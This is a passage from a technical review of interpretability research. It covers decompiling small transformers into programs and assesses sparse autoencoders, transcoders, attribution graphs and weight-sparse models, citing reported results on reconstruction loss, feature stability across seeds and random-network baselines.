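Attention also gives some weight to other numbers, so a1 is a blend. The MLP in the third line picks out the largest entry, or produces the end marker if no entry stands out. The library contains an operation that keeps only the largest entry, but it didn't match this MLP well enough, probably because of the end-marker rule. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues write in *Decompiling Transformers*, an online summary with browsable programs, that the first line does most of the computation.

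The compiled program, sort_unique, works quite differently:

| | Compiled | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 2 | 1 |
| Method | Count the smaller tokens, then move each token to its target position | Find the next larger token |
| Uses positions | Yes | No |
| Stores target_pos | Yes | No |
| Output | The whole list at once | One token at a time |

Removing superposition from the trained model would not turn it into the compiled one, because the trained model has no variable like target_pos. The two differ partly because the trained model writes one token at a time, so it can use its last output and only has to find the next token, while the compiled model has to place all tokens at once. All ten sorting models trained from different seeds generalised and had the same pruned circuit, and their corresponding tables had an average correlation of 0.96.

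The program only approximates the model. Its output matched the model's on 95% of inputs after pruning and 90% after the final simplifications.

### Programs from narrow models

The sorting model has 256 dimensions and its program uses only about 150 tokens, so the tokens could all have orthogonal directions. The models for copying a list without repeated tokens are a better test of shared dimensions, because they have the same number of tokens and at least 150 positions but only 64 dimensions.

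Suppose the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the model has just written 14. The first layer copies each token to the position after it, so the position of 23 also holds a 14. In the second layer, the new 14 attends to the position whose previous token was 14 and copies the 23 from there. Researchers call this an induction head and have also found it in language models.

When the second head reads the stream, each position holds its own index, its current token and its previous token. These three variables have at least 450 possible values in total, of which three are active at a time. This is mild superposition, with interference of about √(3/64), or 0.22, by the √(k/d) estimate used earlier.

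The overlap shows up in the program's tables. An exact "k==q" table for 150 tokens has rank 150, but any table calculated through 64 dimensions has rank at most 64, so the learned table can't be exact. In the simplest case, where the table contains the overlaps between 150 vectors of length one, the largest wrong entry must be at least 0.095, by the Welch bound. If the scores are large enough, the softmax makes errors of this size harmless.

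Huang and colleagues could replace every operation in this program with a primitive, including the inexact table, which became an exact one. Agreement with the model rose from 92% to 94%, and accuracy on the task from 93% to 100%. So the overlaps between tokens don't seem to help the algorithm, although some of the improvement may come from repairing damage the pruning did.

The appendix also lists models that failed. Their widths make it unlikely that a lack of dimensions was the reason:

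| Task | Width | Tokens, without markers | Program found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying without repeated tokens | 64 | 150 | Yes |
| The same task, another model | 256 | 150 | No |
| Copying backwards without repeated tokens | 64 | 150 | Yes |
| The same task, another model | 256 | 150 | No |
| Copying with many repetitions | 256 | 2 | No |
| Parity | 256 | 2 | No |

On both tasks without repeated tokens, the narrow model had a recoverable program and a model four times as wide did not. A different 256-dimensional model for copying backwards did have one. Every model in the table without a recoverable program also failed to generalise to longer inputs. Huang and colleagues didn't measure superposition, and a wide model may have overlapping directions too, but the pattern suggests that whether a program can be recovered depends more on the algorithm the model learned than on its width.

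Some other narrow models are weaker evidence. The model for the language of strings with an even number of a's has 16 dimensions and at least 150 positions, but it only has to represent whether the distance from the start is odd or even, which it could do in very few dimensions.

### MLPs and large tables

The method avoids superposition because it starts with variables whose directions are known. It loses this advantage when an MLP computes something new. If a primitive matches the MLP, the output has named dimensions again. Otherwise, Huang and colleagues trace the output forward to the next-token scores or attention scores it affects, and compare these with sample inputs. They did this for the MLPs in the sorting and bracket programs, so their account of those MLPs is based on examples. They acknowledge that tracing can fail, for instance when an MLP's output passes through attention and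 then another MLP, but they found no program in which variables were left without interpretable dimensions.

Even a matching primitive may explain little. One model copies strings drawn from a vocabulary of 16 tokens, in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats. Its first MLP combines the current token with the two before it. The program gives every combination of three tokens its own dimension, so it needs at least 4,096 dimensions, compared with 256 in the model. A linear map can then represent any function of the three tokens, so the match shows which tokens the MLP uses but not what it does with them. The next select line needs a table with nearly 17 million entries. The number of lines is therefore a poor measure of how simple a program is, even if it doesn't depend on the model's width.

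An earlier checkpoint of the same model had a simpler program with no MLP. This program compared the two tokens of each pair in separate selectors and added the scores. Both versions were more than 99% accurate on the longest inputs, so further training made the mechanism harder to read without noticeably improving its accuracy.

### Does a failure mean that there is no program?

Huang and colleagues argue that a model that doesn't generalise probably has no short program, so one shouldn't expect to decompile it. They regard failures to decompile these models as a finding about transformers. But they concede that the method could miss a short program if it can't linearise layer norm or split the MLPs.

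All 11 unsuccessful models in the main results failed at the first stage, where no pruned version with linear layer norm reached 90% agreement. When Huang and colleagues pruned these models with their original layer norm, most still needed a large share of their connections. This supports the view that the models failed because their mechanisms are complicated, not just because of the linear approximation.

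The five formal languages on which models generalised but had no recoverable program are harder to explain. One failure is expected in theory, because the language is beyond C-RASP, the dialect that earlier work had linked to generalisation. But another of the languages consists of balanced brackets nested at most three deep, and its model was 100% accurate at all tested lengths. The method succeeded for depths of two, four and twelve, and changing one threshold in the depth-four program would make it correct for depth three. A third language only forbids three zeros in a row, which a program could check by looking at the last few symbols. These models may use a more complicated mechanism, but the failures could equally come from the method.

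Compiled models could help settle this, since each is known to have a short program. If the method failed on a compressed Tracr model that still followed its program, the failure would be due to the method. However, Tracr models have no layer norm, so they would not test the linear approximation.

### One task at a time

Each of these models learned a single task. In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues say that a whole language model probably can't be decompiled into a short program, but that it may contain short programs for particular tasks. They mention induction heads as a sign that this is plausible, and leave the search for such programs to future work.

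Size would be one difficulty. For GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, the formula gives more than 10²⁶ lines. Pruning in stages avoids writing out all these lines, but it only helps if most connections are unnecessary. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single token-by-token table would have about 2.5 billion entries. The method also assumes that the model has a separate embedding for each position, which many newer language models lack.

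The lack of named variables is probably a greater obstacle. Sorting and copying need little beyond the tokens and their positions. A language model also represents properties such as "is written in French", which it computes from many tokens, partly in its MLPs. The embedding matrix has no row for such a property, so researchers must find its direction before they can use the property as a program variable.

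## Dictionary learning in large language models

Researchers mostly use SAEs and transcoders to find such directions in a language model. They can't score the results as they do on synthetic data, because there is no source program or list of true features to compare with. They also don't know how many features the model has, so they have to guess how many latents a dictionary needs and how many should be active at once. In the toy experiments described earlier, guessing too low gave wrong directions. A language model also uses the same heads and MLP layers for many tasks, so nobody can assign one variable to each component the way InterpBench does.

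The available evidence is indirect, and it comes in several kinds:

| Evidence | What it concerns | Causal test |
|---|---|---|
| The model's loss when reconstructions replace its activations | A whole dictionary | Yes, but of all latents together |
| Short descriptions that predict when a latent is active | Single features | No |
| Agreement between training runs | Single features | No |
| Removing or changing latents | Single features or groups of them | Yes |
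| Attribution graphs, which link the features behind one answer | The steps on one prompt | Yes, by changing features |
| Circuits in models trained to have few connections | The algorithm for one narrow task | Yes, by removing parts |

### What a reconstruction costs

If an SAE captures everything the model needs, the model should predict text just as well from the SAE's reconstructions as from its own activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports how much worse nine models predict text from the reconstructions. The losses below are in nats (units of the natural logarithm), and an increase of 0.1 means the model assigns about 10% less probability to the correct next token on average.

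| Model | Loss without SAE | Increase with SAE | Increase with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

These increases are small in absolute terms but substantial relative to the differences between models, so the reconstructions are missing a good part of whatever the larger models do better. With the SAE in place, Pythia-6.9B has a loss of 3.205, slightly worse than the intact Pythia-1.4B, which has a fifth as many parameters. For Gemma-2-9B, the SAE removes a little over a third of the advantage over Gemma-2-2B.

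The last column shows how much the SAE degrades the model when the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most, bypasses it. The bypass reduced the degradation by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B but by at most 11% in the other models, so in most of the models the degradation comes mainly from something else.

Even a small increase in loss would not show that the directions are right. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) saves memory by restricting each feature direction to a few dimensions of the residual stream, chosen at random before training. In Qwen2.5-3B, directions confined to 7 of the 2,048 dimensions each still achieved 84% of the loss recovery of an ordinary SAE. Loss recovery is the share of the increase in loss from zeroing the activations that the reconstructions avoid. If a feature of the model is spread evenly over all dimensions, a direction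 confined to seven of them has a cosine of at most √(7/2048), or about 0.06, with it. Most of these directions must therefore be wrong despite their loss recovery, unless the model's features happen to lie in very few dimensions.

### Interpretable features in random transformers

Researchers can't interpret hundreds of thousands of latents by hand, so they usually have a language model write a short description of each one from text on which it is active. In a test called fuzzing, a language model is given the description and some passages with marked tokens, and must identify the passages in which the latent was active on the marked tokens. If it is usually right, the latent counts as interpretable.

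Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked what such scores are worth by applying the same procedure to networks that had learned little or nothing. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, each in five variants:

| Variant | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
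| Randomized except embeddings | Learned | Random |
| Fully randomized | Random | Random |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Learned |

In the second and third variants, the random weights had the same mean and variance as the learned weights they replaced. This matters because the scale of the weights affects how activations grow from layer to layer.

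Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream with 64 latents per dimension, or 262,144 latents per SAE for the largest model. They trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of text, with 32 latents active at a time. They drew 100 latents from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B both to write the descriptions and to perform the fuzzing test.

For Pythia-6.9B, the ROC curves of the trained model and the three random variants overlapped, and only the control was close to chance. In the smallest model, the random variants scored noticeably lower than the trained one, but this gap narrowed as the models grew, so the scores were least informative for the larger models, which people most want to understand. Reconstruction quality was also closer between trained and random models than between either and the control. Training some of the SAEs on ten times as much text made no qualitative difference.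 The scores also barely changed with the quality of the SAE. In Pythia-1B, SAEs with only two latents per dimension and four active at a time reconstructed the activations clearly worse, but their latents were about as interpretable.

A random network can have interpretable features because its input already has them. Each position holds one of about 50,000 tokens. If z is the vector with a 1 for this token and D contains one direction per token, the activation is x = zD. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W gives xW = z(DW), which keeps the sparse code z but changes the directions from D to DW. An SAE can therefore recover the tokens. Real layers are not linear, but in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, the outputs of random MLPs were at least as easy to represent sparsely as their inputs. The control does not show this pattern because its tokens have no fixed directions.

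The examples fit this explanation. One latent in layer 12 of an untrained Pythia-6.9B was active on the word "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches or running shoes. To measure how typical this is, Heap and colleagues calculated the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens, which is low if the latent is active on only one or a few tokens. The entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. The SAEs therefore did find something in trained models that random ones lack, as Heap and colleagues stress, but the average score doesn't show it.

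If someone replaced all the layers of the counting program, frac_prevs, with random ones, an SAE could still have a latent that is active exactly when the token is an x. The description "the letter x" would pass any fuzzing test, although the model would no longer count anything. An accurate description therefore shows only that one can read a property from the activations. To call the property a program variable, one also has to show that the model computes it or receives it as input, and that a later step uses it. Comparison with a random network helps test whether the model computes the property, but only an intervention can show that a later step uses it.

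The baselines in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* randomize the SAE instead of the model. Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder or the decoder at random values, or required each decoder direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Their main tests used SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B.

| | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
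| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding given concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most worrying because causal editing measures whether changing latents has a precise effect on the model's behaviour. Passing an intervention test is evidently not enough if random directions also pass it.

However, the mildest restriction still lets directions move a lot. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can move until its cosine with the feature is 0.6 and still satisfy the 0.8 limit. That is closer than an ordinary SAE came to the known directions in the sparse transformer, on average. These SAEs may therefore score well partly because their directions moved toward real features, so the completely frozen versions are the fairer test of what random directions can do.

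### Different seeds, different features

Two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same features if there is a unique set to find. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They matched the latents one to one and counted a latent as shared if its cosine similarity to its match was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 30% of latents were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% between SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

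The latents without a counterpart were less interpretable on average, but some had excellent descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. The latent matched with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.10 and responded to something unrelated. Anyone who trained only that other SAE might have concluded that the model has no such feature.

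Two SAEs with little overlap could both be correct if the model has millions of features and each SAE finds a different subset. Random subsets would overlap more in larger dictionaries, but Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less. The explanation could still hold if SAEs find the frequent features first and then differ in which rare ones they find. This would fit their finding that the most frequently active latents tended to recur in all nine SAEs. Longer training also increased agreement, as did the older type of SAE with a sparsity penalty, so part of the disagreement comes from the training method. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

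How much the disagreement matters depends on which latents it affects. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is much higher than the pairwise figures above, but the model and dictionary were different and only the decoder directions had to match. Most latents reappeared either almost every time or almost never.

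Gerasimov and colleagues then removed latents from the reconstruction and passed the result on to the rest of the model. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one, because unstable latents were active on only 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Removing the unstable latents still had much less effect on the model's loss. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while stable latents more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. The removal experiment is causal evidence that stable latents carry most of the information the model uses, but it doesn't test whether their descriptions are accurate.

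The unstable latents differed individually from seed to seed, but together they spanned similar subspaces each time, so they were not random noise. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that SAEs often find the right region but divide it up differently. Compiled transformers would present a similar problem, because a variable there is also a subspace, and an SAE cannot determine where the variable's values lie if it isn't categorical. The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which lies along a curve in a few dimensions, could plausibly cause this kind of disagreement. But the subspaces measured here have an effective dimension of about 60% of the residual stream's width, which is far too large for any single variable, so finding them is only a small step towards finding variables.

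### Transcoders on language models

In the sparse transformer described earlier, transcoders recovered known directions better than SAEs did. On language models, one can only compare how well their latents can be described and how much they cost. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, did this for the MLP layers of several models. Their best version, the skip transcoder, adds a linear map from the layer's input x to the usual sum of features:

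f(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂.

All the dictionaries in this comparison had 32 active latents. The loss figures are percentage increases in the model's loss.

| Model | Latents | Fuzzing accuracy, SAE | Fuzzing accuracy, skip transcoder | Loss increase, SAE | Loss increase, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 74.6% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 65,536 | 78.4% | 89.5% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
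| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 77.2% | 85.7% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 80.5% | 84.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

Skip transcoders were more interpretable than SAEs and increased the loss less in every model. A plain transcoder on Pythia-160M was almost as interpretable as the skip transcoder, at 85.4%, but increased the loss by 1.23%, more than the SAE did. The skip transcoder's smaller increase in loss therefore comes from its linear map, which isn't made of features and which Paulo and colleagues left for others to interpret. Feature absorption was about as common in transcoders as in SAEs.

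Random transformers also passed the fuzzing test. The results show that transcoder latents are easier to describe, but they can't show that the model uses them as variables. Paulo and colleagues expected skip transcoders to be good for tracing circuits but did not test this.

### Tracing the steps behind an answer

At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to follow computations through a whole model. Their cross-layer transcoder has features at every layer. Each feature reads from the residual stream at its own layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If a(k) contains the feature activations at layer k, the reconstructed MLP output at layer l is

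ŷ(l) = Σ a(k) W(k→l),

summed over all layers k up to l. They trained such transcoders with 300,000 to 10 million features on an 18-layer language model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

When the features of the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model replaced all MLP layers at once, with nothing else added, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, to leave out trivial predictions, so the two probably agree more often on ordinary text.

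Ameisen and colleagues therefore study one prompt at a time. They add whatever the transcoder missed on that prompt as separate error terms, and keep the attention patterns and layer norm scaling factors fixed at their original values. The corrected model then gives exactly the original output, and features affect each other linearly. If feature s has activation a_s and is connected to feature t with weight w, it contributes a_s·w to the input of t. That input is the sum of all such contributions, so an attribution graph can show exactly how much each earlier feature, token or error term added.

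In one example, the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features for writing that word's first letter in the right place, and these lead to a feature for writing "DAG". Other features represent being inside an acronym that begins with N. The computation takes several steps, and someone could write its intermediate values as lines of a program.

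The complete graphs can have millions of connections even for short prompts. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by only 20%, but the pruned graphs can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

The evidence for the graph comes from interventions, not from the exact match in output, which the error terms guarantee. Ameisen and colleagues changed the original model's activations along a feature's direction and checked whether later features and the output changed as the graph predicted. They report that the results were generally consistent with the graphs qualitatively, with some deviations. This tests individual steps causally, but less strictly than interchange interventions on compiled circuits, where the program predicts the exact output after every swap.

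The largest gap is attention, because an attribution graph shows what information a head moves but not why the head attends where it does. In the acronym example, the word "National" hardly appears in the graph, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly through the attention patterns. For some algorithms, a graph would leave out the central step. The compiled sorting program, sort_unique, uses its variable target_pos only to decide where the second attention layer attends. A graph with fixed attention would show tokens arriving in the right order but not what target_pos is for.

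Cross-layer features can also hide steps. Suppose an early MLP computes A, and a later one computes B from A alone. A cross-layer feature for A can also write the later layer's output for B, so the transcoder doesn't need a feature for B. This is sparser, since one feature is active instead of two, but the graph then shows one step where the model takes two. Changing A in the original model would not expose the mistake, because the output changes either way. To expose it, one would have to block B while leaving A unchanged.

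Above all, a graph explains only one answer. Recovering a general algorithm that covers every input would require the connections between features that hold across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues calculated these too and used them to explain how the model adds small numbers, but found them often harder to interpret because of interference between weights, the problem that Olah and colleagues had demonstrated in toy models.

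### Training models with fewer connections

One can train a model to be less tangled from the start instead of untangling it afterward. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code, keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step and setting the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many dimensions. The models can also be wider than a dense model with the same number of nonzero weights, so more concepts can have their own dimensions.

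To compare sparse and dense models, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that still reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the right answer, when they replaced everything outside the circuit with its average value. When the sparse and dense models had the same general loss on Python code, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections. When they removed only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed. By this measure the circuits are sufficient and necessary, although Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacement with averages isn't a complete test.

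They worked out three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP layer computes two values at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second. In RASP, this attention step would be a select followed by an aggregate.

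The second circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" value over all tokens so far and writes the result to a single dimension, much as the counting program does with frac_prevs. Training produced this numerical encoding without a compiler. A later head compares the average with a threshold to detect nested lists.

Because this account covers the whole algorithm, it predicts errors. In a long list, the same brackets make up a smaller share of the tokens, so the average should fall below the threshold and the model should leave out a bracket. The sparse model did leave one out, as did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list also caused an error in the sparse model, as expected. The bracket program that Huang and colleagues recovered avoids the first error by comparing bracket shares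 with the start marker's share, which shrinks at the same rate. Predicting failures on new inputs is stronger evidence than most SAE studies provide, but it covers only one narrow task.

The third circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines it, and a later head uses the name to look up the type. Gao and colleagues were less sure of the details of this circuit. They also doubt that anyone could have found the second and third circuits without examples of the task. The components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, compared with 283 for the main components of the bracket circuit.

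Reduced superposition does not account for all of this, because sparse training also encourages two other features of compiled transformers, mostly zero weights and variables that lie on the axes. As with the rotated compiled model, rotating a weight-sparse model's residual stream would make its circuits much harder to find without adding any superposition. Some superposition also remains in the more complex circuits, where Gao and colleagues found concepts spread over several nodes that also serve other tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models.

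Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Making a model of fixed size sparser also makes it less capable. Larger models have a better tradeoff between ability and circuit size, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect such models ever to match the most capable dense ones, and hope at best to reach the level of the 2020 model GPT-3.

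They also tried to explain existing dense models by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps called bridges that translate activations between the two at every layer. They then changed one value in a sparse circuit and transferred the change to the dense model. When they changed the value for the type of quotation mark, the dense model became much more likely to end a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. In a second task, making a line that begins with "return" look like one that begins with "while" raised the probability of a colon, but less steeply. Both dense and sparse models had only four layers. The edits show that a feature found in the sparse model can control a dense one, but they don't show that the dense model follows the same circuit.
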